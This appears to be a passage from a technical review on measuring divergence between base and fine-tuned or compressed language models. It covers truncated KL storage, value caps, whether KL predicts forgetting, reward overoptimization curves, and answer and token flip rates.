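If both models fit in memory, the experimenter can compute each per-token KL immediately and discard the logits. If the models have to run one after the other, the experimenter has to store the first model's distributions. Nikolić and colleagues give the sizes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. A full next-token distribution in a 16-bit format takes about 485 KB, or roughly 500 GB for a million response tokens. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens, with four bytes for each token's ID and four for its log-probability, takes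 480 bytes per position, or less than half a gigabyte for the same million tokens.

Truncating the list of token probabilities requires some way to handle the probability left out. Nikolić and colleagues keep each model's own top k tokens and rescale each list to add up to 1. If a token in the first model's list is missing from the second model's list, they apply a value cap by setting its log-probability under the second model to a floor of −10, a probability of about 0.000045.

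Felicio keeps the first model's top 64 tokens and combines all the others into a single tail entry. The second model's probabilities for the same 64 tokens come from its full output, and its tail entry is the remaining probability, so neither distribution needs rescaling or a floor.

The table compares the two methods at four positions, with k = 2 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Fine-tuned model | Base model | Full KL (nats) | Rescaled, with floor | With tail entry |
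|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 10⁻⁹, B 0.7, C 0.3 | 9.85 | 4.49 | 9.85 |
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 0.29, B 0.4, C 0.31 | 0.38 | 4.59 | 0.38 |
| A 0.6, B 0.3, four others 0.025 each | A 0.4, B 0.2, four others 0.1 each | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.099, D 0.001 | A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.001, D 0.099 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the fine-tuned model often produces a token to which the base model gives almost no probability. In the second, token A falls just outside the base model's top two. The floor treats both cases the same, so it understates the first KL by more than half and makes the second 12 times too large, which reverses their order. In the third row, the base model gives more probability to tokens outside the list, but rescaling removes that difference.

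The tail entry fails only in the last row, where the change is entirely among the combined tokens. By the data processing inequality, this method always gives a lower bound on the full-vocabulary KL. With 64 tokens the loss is usually small. Across the 802 compressed or otherwise altered models that Felicio tested, the median ratio of full-vocabulary KL to truncated KL was 1.003. Most of the text in those tests was generated by always choosing the most probable token, and text sampled at temperature 1 may include more positions with a large tail. Fine-tuned models may also differ from compressed ones, so it is worth computing the KL both ways on a few thousand positions and reporting the ratio.

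The list must come from the first model in the KL. On fine-tuned outputs, the list then includes tokens that fine-tuning made common, even if they were rare before. The experimenter should also save the log-probability of the sampled token, which may not be on the list, so that k1 can be computed as a check.

An exact alternative is to store the network's final internal state at each position and reapply the output layer later. A state of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB in a 16-bit format, about a sixtieth of the full distribution above.

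### When a value cap hides the largest changes

A floor of −10 on log-probabilities understates the KL whenever the fine-tuned model uses a token to which the base model gives a probability below 0.000045. Such tokens often reflect the changes that matter most, such as a new product name, a new format marker or the first word of an action the base model almost never took. A cap on each token's KL also understates large changes. If the cap is 1 nat, a changed digit that contributes 1.76 nats counts the same as any other change of 1 nat or more.

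A capped total also can't be used to limit how often a behaviour can occur, as the full KL can. Suppose the base model takes a harmful action once in a billion responses and the fine-tuned model takes it in 1% of them, and that the action depends on one token. The KL is 0.151 nats, but the floor reduces it to 0.044. Using 0.044 in the data processing inequality would imply that the action can occur in at most 0.3% of responses, less than a third of the true rate.

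Most infinite KL results come from rounding small probabilities to zero. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits in FP32 avoids this. But an infinite KL is correct if fine-tuning added a token to the vocabulary and the fine-tuned model uses it, because the base model could never have produced those responses. The report should then give the KL as infinite, with the share of responses that contain the token, instead of replacing the zero probability with an arbitrary floor, as people often do.

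If a cap is unavoidable, the report should state its value, the share of positions that reached it and how much of the capped total came from those positions, because even a small share of positions can account for most of the true drift.

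## Training experiments that test whether KL predicts lost abilities

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Several teams have trained models in different ways and checked whether those with a larger KL from the base model forget more. They often do, but models with similar KLs can forget very different amounts. The best-known study also measures KL on prompts from the new task, although the forgetting occurs on other tasks.

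### Earlier work on reward and KL

In a related study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models to score well on a proxy reward model, a network that imperfectly imitates a judge's preferences. A "gold" reward model served as the judge, and its scores showed whether the responses had really improved. With enough training, the gold score peaked and then fell, which they called overoptimization.

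"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes the gold score as a function of the KL on fine-tuned outputs. For RL, the gold score is R = d(α − β ln d), where d = √KL and α and β are constants fitted to the data. It peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and the gain falls to zero at 54.6 nats. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20.1 nats. Since α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, the KL at which further training starts to lower the gold score also depends on them.

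The relationship between KL and the gold score also depends on the method. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. RL needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reach the point where further optimization lowered it. Adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score.

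*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats KL as a budget and studies how large it should be for a given number of human comparisons, because the peak depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. All three papers concern how well a model does what it was trained to do, so they don't show whether it lost other abilities.

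### The language-model experiments in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and RL on the same prompts, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. The RL runs rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty.

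Six benchmarks were used to measure forgetting, with HellaSwag and WinoGrande testing common sense, TruthfulQA factual accuracy, MMLU general knowledge, IFEval instruction following and HumanEval programming. RL raised accuracy on the new task with almost no change in these scores, while SFT lowered them. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp fall in the benchmark scores.

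A quadratic fit of forgetting against KL for these runs had an R² of 0.71, so it accounts for 71% of the variance in forgetting. The remaining 29% still allows large errors for individual models. If the runs' forgetting scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the fit would typically miss by 5.4 points, and a model with a predicted loss of 5 points could have lost nothing, or 15.

Their measure is KL(q||p), averaged over the new task's prompts. They chose those prompts because nobody can list everything a chat model could do before fine-tuning. But the appendix doesn't state how they estimated KL for the language models, where the scored text came from, or how many tokens they included. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) test the finding in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* and describe the measure as an average per-token KL on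 the training data. If the scored text was the training responses, the result is not a full-sequence KL in either direction. So we can't convert the fitted curve into a limit in nats per response.

### A toy task where KL is exact

The same researchers also built a small task called ParityMNIST, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Each output is a single label, so KL can be calculated without sampling error or any effect from response length.

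In this task, equally accurate models can have different KLs. Suppose that for an even digit, the base network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02.

| Fine-tuned network's output for an even digit | Accuracy | KL(p‖q), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Each even label with probability 0.2 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 0 or 4, with probability 0.5 each | 100% | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 100% | 1.71 |

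One SFT run used the labels in the last row and another used those in the middle row. RL rewarded any label of the right parity, so the network could stay close to the labels in the first row.

Across about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved during training, forgetting followed the same curve against KL for RL and both kinds of SFT. A quadratic in KL(q||p) had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for KL(p||q) and 0.80 for total variation. R² was between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved, and between 0.52 and 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activations. All of these quantities tend to grow as training continues, so longer training alone would give each of them some correlation with forgetting, but something more must explain KL's higher R².

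The researchers then trained a network on "oracle" labels, drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base network's. In the table's example, that distribution is the first row. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL at the same accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the target distribution and forgetting fell as they had predicted. But it doesn't isolate KL as the cause. Fitting the oracle labels takes the smallest correction to what the network already does, so it probably also reduces internal changes that could themselves cause forgetting.

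### Why RL usually moves less

Suppose a base model q solves a problem 40% of the time. If we discard its wrong answers and rescale the probabilities of the correct ones to sum to 1, the new distribution p has a KL(p||q) of ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats. By the data processing inequality, no model p that always solves the problem can have a lower KL(p||q).

RL does something similar in small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, these steps lead to the accurate model closest to the starting one. The proof requires a family of distributions with a particular geometry, which neural networks generally don't have. It also concerns KL(p||q), whereas they predict forgetting with KL(q||p). SFT on another model's solutions doesn't tend towards the closest accurate model.

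Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own samples and can also learn from wrong answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two trained on the model's own samples and two on fixed text, and one method in each pair used wrong answers. At the same accuracy, both methods that used the model's own samples caused less forgetting and had a smaller KL, while using wrong answers made little difference.

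### A second account of the two KL directions

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and they too attribute this to training on the model's own samples. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks the models weren't trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests. SFT on MMLU raised Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average accuracy on the other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. Removing RL's KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

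Their theory also compares two directions of KL, but measures them against an optimal model for the new task rather than the base model. SFT minimises KL(optimal||trained), and RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(trained||optimal). One might expect RL to forget more, because KL(trained||optimal) can stay low even when the trained model drops some of the optimal model's behaviour.

They tested this with bell curves in place of language models. When a single curve had to move from the old behaviour to the new, RL lost slightly more of its overlap with the old behaviour than SFT did (0.70 compared with 0.64). When the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, RL moved the new curve and left the old one nearly unchanged, while SFT lost 0.12 of its overlap. RL also began to forget when the new behaviour was further away.

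*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model mathematically. Let β be the probability the model gives to old behaviour. If the training data contain only new behaviour that doesn't overlap with the old, the part of the SFT loss that depends on β is −ln(1 − β), which is lowest at β = 0, so the model should abandon the old behaviour completely. If a share λ of the data shows old behaviour, the loss becomes −λ ln β − (1 − λ) ln(1 − β), which is lowest at β = λ.

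In the same analysis, RL preserves old behaviour because its target distribution includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons depend on the two targets as well as the direction of KL. The bell curves also leave out prompts. On any one prompt, making new behaviour more probable makes old behaviour less probable, but a chat model has separate distributions for questions about contracts and questions about recipes. Learning about contracts can harm its answers about recipes only because both use the same weights, and neither theory explains when that harm occurs.

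### Similar KLs with different forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested the *RL's Razor* predictor directly on their two smallest models, estimating KL(q||p) from 100 evaluation examples per run. The table shows six of the 18 runs. "Self-SFT" means SFT on the base model's own correct responses.

| Model | Training | KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Self-SFT on MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
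| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | RL on Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT on MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Self-SFT on instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SFT on instructions | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RL on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for 27% of the variance in forgetting. Forgetting has a standard deviation of about 12 points, and predictions from the line would still typically be off by about 11. The rank correlation is only 0.54, so the few very large KL values on Countdown, up to 1,255, don't explain the weak fit.

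For each model and task, the RL run had both a lower KL and less forgetting than the SFT and Self-SFT runs. But KL was no help in choosing between SFT and Self-SFT, since the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons between them.

Self-SFT is also a partial test of the oracle idea on language models. The base model's correct responses come from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model, just as the oracle labels did. Yet after Self-SFT on MMLU, the Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks and had a KL of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for RL. Training on a limited sample from a nearby distribution doesn't guarantee that the model ends up near it. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting considerably in two Qwen models.

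Other tests also give mixed results. *TMS* (2026), which proposes an SFT method that stays closer to the model's own outputs, found that forgetting rose steadily with KL on new-task prompts. KL and forgetting were both high for the standard SFT methods and both low for RL and the proposed method. A gap like this between two groups can produce a strong trend even if KL predicts little of the variation in forgetting within either group.

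Padmanabhan and colleagues instead trained chat models on documents, either invented news stories or biomedical texts. The table shows how strongly forgetting correlated with per-token KL on the training domain.

| Model | Training documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
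| Qwen-2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Its sign is therefore weak evidence of whether the relationship holds or reverses.

The same study found that ordinary fine-tuning mostly damaged the skills that chat training had improved, such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. For three of the four models, the correlation between a skill's improvement in chat training and its later loss was at least 0.83.

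Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, using the same Qwen model and chemistry dataset family as *RL's Razor*. Their RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than their SFT model, despite a larger KL from the base model. They measured KL on the old tasks, where it should be most informative. But they started RL from the SFT model, so the two models aren't separate fine-tunes of the base model, and they don't publish the KL values. The result needs repeating with RL started from the base model and the KL values reported.

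### How the learning rate changes the comparison

Some of the forgetting in these comparisons comes from the SFT settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated SFT from *Retaining by Doing* and from a later paper by Shenfeld and other colleagues, with a range of learning rates and batch sizes. On a tool-use task, gentler settings lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the new task by about 1 point but reduced its loss on other abilities by 9.3 points. In the MMLU experiment where Llama-3.1-8B had forgotten so much, they found an SFT setting that matched RL's accuracy with essentially no forgetting.

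Training on the model's own outputs still had some advantages. The researchers compared SFT with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the correct answer guides the model's own attempts. When they chose settings based on accuracy on both new and old tasks, the two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. With bar exam questions as the new task, SFT gained 23.3 points on it and lost 9.9 on old tasks, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

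These results weaken the claim that a model must train on its own samples to avoid forgetting. They don't refute the link between KL and forgetting, because Joshi and colleagues didn't measure KL and the gentler settings may have reduced it. The team tracked the size of the weight changes and the loss on the new task, but neither predicted severe forgetting.

They also found that most losses were on tests where the model has to write a response, such as programming and following instructions. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA were fairly stable. These are four of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor*, so a different mix of tests could give a different curve for the same models and KLs.

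### Why there is no safe KL value

A correlation across training runs shows that runs with a larger KL tended to forget more, for the models, tasks and settings tested. It can't give a threshold for other fine-tunes, partly because any gain in accuracy requires some KL, by the data processing inequality. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL and forgetting in a proof, but only for models that do equally well on the new task.

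KL(q||p) can also rise even when users wouldn't notice a difference. If the base model is wrong 10% of the time, reducing the fine-tuned model's error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the minimum KL from 0.14 to 1.06 nats.

The choice of prompts matters even more. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting based on the KL measured on old-task prompts. Like Pinsker's inequality, this limit doesn't apply to KL measured on new-task prompts. A model that learns to answer contract questions in French may have a KL of hundreds of nats on those questions and be unchanged on everything else. For the same reason, according to the paper, KL penalties in training prevent forgetting only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones.

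Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a KL penalty can be unreliable. Training on the news stories lowered Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it. The penalty helped the smallest Qwen model, whose score fell from 72.7 to 70.0 with the penalty and to 64.4 without it.

*GFT* (2026), which proposes another fine-tuning method, still uses KL on the training data as a proxy for "distributional drift, and hence forgetting". It also reports benchmark scores, which are the evidence that the method preserves abilities. A low KL on the training data adds little to that evidence.

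KL can still save testing time within one project. An experimenter could take ten checkpoints with similar accuracy on the new task, measure KL the same way for each, and run the benchmarks on all ten. If forgetting rises steadily with KL, the experimenter can reasonably use KL to choose which later checkpoints from the same recipe to test first. A new dataset, base model or training method requires new benchmark runs. Measuring KL on general prompts is also useful, because a full-sequence KL of 0.02 nats there would limit the average change in how often any behaviour occurs on those prompts to 10 percentage points, whatever the training method.

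## Answer agreement between the two models

People who use a fine-tuned model see its answers, not its probabilities. Several studies of compressed models show how the number of changed answers or tokens relates to KL divergence and total variation. These relationships may not hold for fine-tuning, which changes a model differently than compression does.

### Four ways to compare responses

| Measure | What the experimenter compares | Answer key needed? |
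|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | The two final answers, right or wrong | No |
| Correctness flips | Whether each final answer is right | Yes |
| Token flips | The most probable next token after the same text | No |
| Exact text match | The two complete responses | No |

For the first two measures, a program must find the final answer in each response. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which compares older and newer versions of language models, gives typical rules. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the program takes the number after a final marker. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it takes the last boxed answer. If the marker or box is missing, it takes the last number in the response. It then normalizes numbers and LaTeX, a notation for formulas, so that "1,200" and "1200" count as the same.

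These rules can count a change of format as a change of answer. Suppose both models answer that 12 apples are left, but the fine-tuned model no longer uses the marker and ends with "12 apples, enough for 3 days". The program then records its answer as 3. To catch such errors, the experimenter should read some of the disagreements by hand. Responses without a readable answer should be counted separately, so that two of them aren't treated as agreeing.

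Measuring agreement also requires stricter normalization of answers than measuring correctness does. A checker with an answer key may accept both 0.5 and 1/2, but a program that compares the two answers as text would record a disagreement.

### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose the base and fine-tuned models answer the same 1,000 questions.

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
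| Right | Right | 620 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | 160 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 60 |

Both models score 70% on the 1,000 questions. Fine-tuning made 80 correct answers wrong and 80 wrong answers correct, so the correctness flip rate is 16%. The models give the same answer to 780 questions (78%), of which 620 are answered correctly and 160 incorrectly. On another 60 questions (6%), both models are wrong but give different answers.

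None of these numbers can replace the others. If both models score 70%, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 60%. If the flip rate is also known to be 16%, agreement can still be anywhere from 62% to 84%, depending on how often the models give the same wrong answer.

Even two unrelated models would often agree, which makes the 78% agreement less impressive. If each scored 70% on questions with four options, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer in a third of that 9%, or 3% of the time, so they would agree 52% of the time. On yes/no questions they would agree 58% of the time, because two wrong answers always match.

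Researchers who study model updates call the 80 broken answers negative flips. They make up 8% of all questions, but 11.4% of the 700 that the base model got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* defines the negative flip rate the second way, so a report should state which denominator it uses.

### Exact match and long responses

Exact text match works for short outputs such as labels, but for long outputs almost any drift brings it close to zero. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, compared Qwen3-8B with a copy quantized to an average of 5.7 bits per weight. The original model answered 15 varied prompts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. When they teacher-forced those responses through the quantized copy, its most probable token differed from the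 original's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%.

One of the responses, an explanation of car engines for a ten-year-old, has 364 tokens. If each token has an independent 1.9% chance of flipping, the probability that none of them flips is 0.981^364, or about 0.1%. The actual number of flips was 13. All 15 responses had at least one flip, including a 138-token answer about photosynthesis.

Under greedy decoding, the two models' own responses would diverge at the first token flip. Exact match on these prompts would therefore have been 0%, even though the models preferred the same token 98% of the time. Real flips aren't fully independent, and if they cluster in some responses, more of the others will match exactly. Even so, a low score would be a poor measure of the size or importance of the change.

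Helcig and colleagues describe all 124 differences as minor variations in style, such as synonyms and punctuation. But teacher forcing shows only the first token of each alternative. The quantized copy never continued from its own token in this test, so we can't tell whether the rest of a response, including its conclusion, would have changed.

### How accuracy can hide flips

Researchers counted changed predictions before chat models existed. Felicio cites 2016 work on "churn", the disagreement between a classifier and its retrained version, and 2021 work on negative flips. Dutta and colleagues applied the idea to compressed language models in 2024. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

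The flip rate also depended on the task. With two schemes from the bitsandbytes library, it was 12–30% on GSM8K, which requires multi-step reasoning, but only 2–4% on TriviaQA. The definition of a flip leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised the flip counts by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU. In the example above, the 60 such changes would raise the count by 37.5%.

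Compression corrects almost as many answers as it breaks, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way. The explanation depends on the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama-2 70B's top margin averaged 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. A 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

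Suppose a model with these rates starts with 650 right answers out of 1,000. Compression makes about 33 of them wrong and changes 46 of the 350 wrong answers. If a third of those 46 become right, the model gains 15 right answers, and accuracy falls by only 1.7 points although 79 answers have changed. Dutta and colleagues report that the share that become right is typically higher than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. If half became right, accuracy would fall by 0.9 points.

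They also looked for differences that users would notice. GPT-4 graded responses to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Llama-2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 at full precision and 7.02 at 4 bits. When asked for a list of books published after 1980, the 4-bit model included some from 1954. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more on MT-Bench. Some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than the originals, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's grades.

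The rank correlation between KL and flips on MMLU was 0.981 across the models and compression schemes tested, so the two measures ranked the compressed models in nearly the same order. The correlation alone can't be used to predict how many answers will change at a given KL.

### Total variation as a guide to token flips

Felicio examined the numerical relationship using 802 copies of 19 open models, altered in nine ways, including quantization, removing weights, removing layers and adding random noise. Each altered copy and its unaltered original scored the same tokens, which came from the original's greedy response or, in one corpus, from ordinary text. Total variation and KL(unaltered ‖ altered) are averages per token here.

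The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the average total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore meant that the most probable token had changed at roughly 2% of positions, with no adjustment for the model or text.

A simplified case with only two competing tokens shows why the ratio is near 1. Let g be the margin between them, measured as the difference in their log-probabilities, and suppose compression shifts it by a small amount Δg. The total variation at that position is about s(g)·|Δg|, where

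s(g) = e^(−g) / (1 + e^(−g))²

If the margins are evenly spread, with a fraction ρ of positions per nat, the average total variation is ρ|Δg|/2, because s(g) integrates to 1/2 over all positive margins.

A flip occurs only if the margin is smaller than |Δg| and the shift favours the second token. The first condition holds at a share ρ|Δg| of positions. The second holds about half the time if compression shifts the gap in either direction equally often; in Felicio's measurements, 50.4% of shifts at close positions favoured the second token. The flip rate is therefore ρ|Δg|/2 as well, and the ratio is 1. In real distributions, close margins are more common than wide ones and tokens outside the top two also change, but these two effects largely cancel out.

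For small shifts, the flip rate grows roughly in proportion to the shift, while KL grows with its square. The flip rate is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of KL. For a given model and text, one curve fitted all nine kinds of alteration to within 5.5%.

But the multiplier ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. At an average KL of 0.01 nats per token, the square root is 0.1, so between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens would flip. Most of this variation comes from averaging the KL before taking the root. A text with 0.01 nats at every token has the same average KL as a text with 1 nat at one token in 100 and nothing elsewhere. But the average of the per-token square roots, which is closer to what determines the flip rate, is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Mathematics solutions resemble the second text, because most tokens are nearly certain and the divergence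 is concentrated in a few.

This matters when comparing numbers from different reports. Felicio took pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often each measure was lower for the model with more flips.

| Comparison | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
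| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore a good guide within one experiment, and total variation is a better one across experiments.

### The tests on code

Felicio also registered predictions before collecting data on a new kind of text, Python solutions written by eight of the models. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight, and flips still followed roughly the square root of KL. The predictions about the exact relationship with KL were much less accurate. The multiplier missed its predicted value by more than 15% in five models. At least one kind of alteration deviated from the shared KL curve by more than 5.5% in all eight models, and the largest deviation was 43%. The 5.5% limit was stricter than the original claim, and only 38% of the earlier model–text pairs would have met it, but typical deviations from the curve were still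 three times as large on code as on the earlier texts.

In a second registered test, on three models from outside the original study, total variation had some failures too. The median ratio on code was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used one text to predict the flip rate on another, total variation had a much lower median error (9.5–15.6%) than KL (34–53%), but its error for Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10%.

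The number of token flips doesn't determine the number of changed answers either. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on GSM8K (0.10 nats per token) and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can help people choose among compressed models. They collected 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, and ran them on benchmarks for programming, mathematics, tool use, knowledge and instruction following. They measured each version's average per-token KL from the original model on Wikipedia text.

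| Models compared | Qwen: correlation of KL with score | Devstral: correlation of KL with score |
|---|---|---|
| All quantized versions | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Near the original, by KL | 0.00 (17 models) | −0.24 (16 models) |
| Within 1% of the original's score | −0.07 (18 models) | −0.23 (22 models) |

Over the whole range, a larger KL was clearly associated with a lower score. Most of that relationship came from heavily compressed models that had obviously deteriorated. The researchers found no reliable relationship among the models close to the original, which are the ones people would normally choose between.

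To see why, let N be the number of questions, B the number of answers that compression broke and R the number it repaired. The score changes by (R − B)/N. Define the volume of disagreement as V = R + B and its direction as f = R/V, the share of flips that are improvements. Then R = fV and B = (1 − f)V, so

change in score = (R − B)/N = V(2f − 1)/N

In the table of 1,000 questions, V is 160 and f is 0.5, so the score doesn't change. With the same V, 40 repairs and 120 breaks would give f = 0.25 and lower the score by 8 percentage points.

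KL mostly tracked volume. Among the near-original models, its correlation with volume was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, while its correlation with direction was −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, neither statistically significant. Across all the quantized versions, the correlation with direction was stronger, at −0.70 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, because heavily damaged versions break far more answers than they repair.

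The researchers then checked whether a better KL measurement would restore the ranking. When they extended the context from 512 to 8,192 tokens, the correlations in the near-original group were 0.00 and −0.23. When they scored only response tokens, on prompts closer to normal chat use, the correlations were −0.03 and −0.21. They tried 14 variants in all, including medians, high percentiles and the share of matching top tokens, and none produced a significant correlation in that group. The study didn't test a full-sequence total directly, but a total would have the same problem because it also measures the size of the changes, not whether they help.

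KL on individual prompts was little better at predicting which ones a model would fail. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the typical KL was only 8% to 22% higher on prompts that a quantized model failed than on those it passed. The researchers also tested whether KL could predict which of two quantized models had solved a prompt when only one of them had. Across five pairs of models, choosing the model with the lower KL was right 42% to 49% of the time, which is worse than chance.

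### How strong the near-baseline result is

With only 16 or 17 models in a group, a correlation near zero is very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The first definition of "near the original" also partly builds in the result, because the researchers chose the KL cut-off so that the correlation below it would not be significant. The second definition, which they added to check for this, uses only scores and gives a similar result, but restricting the range of scores also tends to weaken a correlation.

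The researchers work at ByteShape, which published ten of the Qwen versions and eight of the Devstral versions. One of its models had the highest Qwen score, although its KL was fairly large for the near-original group. Without the company's two models in that group, the Qwen correlation recalculated from the published scores is about −0.28, which could still easily be due to chance with 15 models. The corresponding Devstral group contains no ByteShape models.

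Helcig and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of several models and found that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as KL rose, even close to the original. This seems at first to contradict the previous result, but they increased one kind of disturbance in one model at a time, whereas the other study compared versions made with different methods. Near the original, the expected loss is also small compared with the variation between runs of the same benchmark. Their own results include a similar reversal, in which one 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B with a KL of 0.0244 nats per token kept 99.9% of the original's score, while another with a KL of 0.0150 kept 99.5%.

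### Why fine-tuning may be different

All of these results come from changes that were not meant to alter the model's behaviour. Felicio expects the ratio of flips to total variation to hold for changes that resemble random noise in the logits, and writes that for fine-tuning it "must be checked, not assumed". Training moves the logits in a chosen direction. In the two-token case, the ratio would be 2 instead of 1 if every small shift favoured the second token, and there would be no flips if every shift favoured the first.

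Larger changes can move the ratio further. The table shows three possible changes to a choice between two tokens.

| Base model | Fine-tuned model | KL on fine-tuned outputs (nats) | Total variation | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.4 | A 0.9, B 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.30 | No |
| A 0.51, B 0.49 | A 0.49, B 0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.1, B 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.80 | Yes |

A fine-tune that mainly makes the model more confident in its existing choices would produce a large KL and few flips, as in the first row, while one that mainly reverses close choices would look like the second row. Some real fine-tuning shows a little of the first pattern. In the reinforcement learning study described earlier, about 30% of the strongly changed positions kept the same most probable token.

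The second row is the near-tie described earlier, where a 2-point change in probability changes the greedy answer. The bounds from KL to behaviour therefore don't apply to greedy answers. They do apply to sampled answers, but even a single model's sampled answers to the same question sometimes differ.

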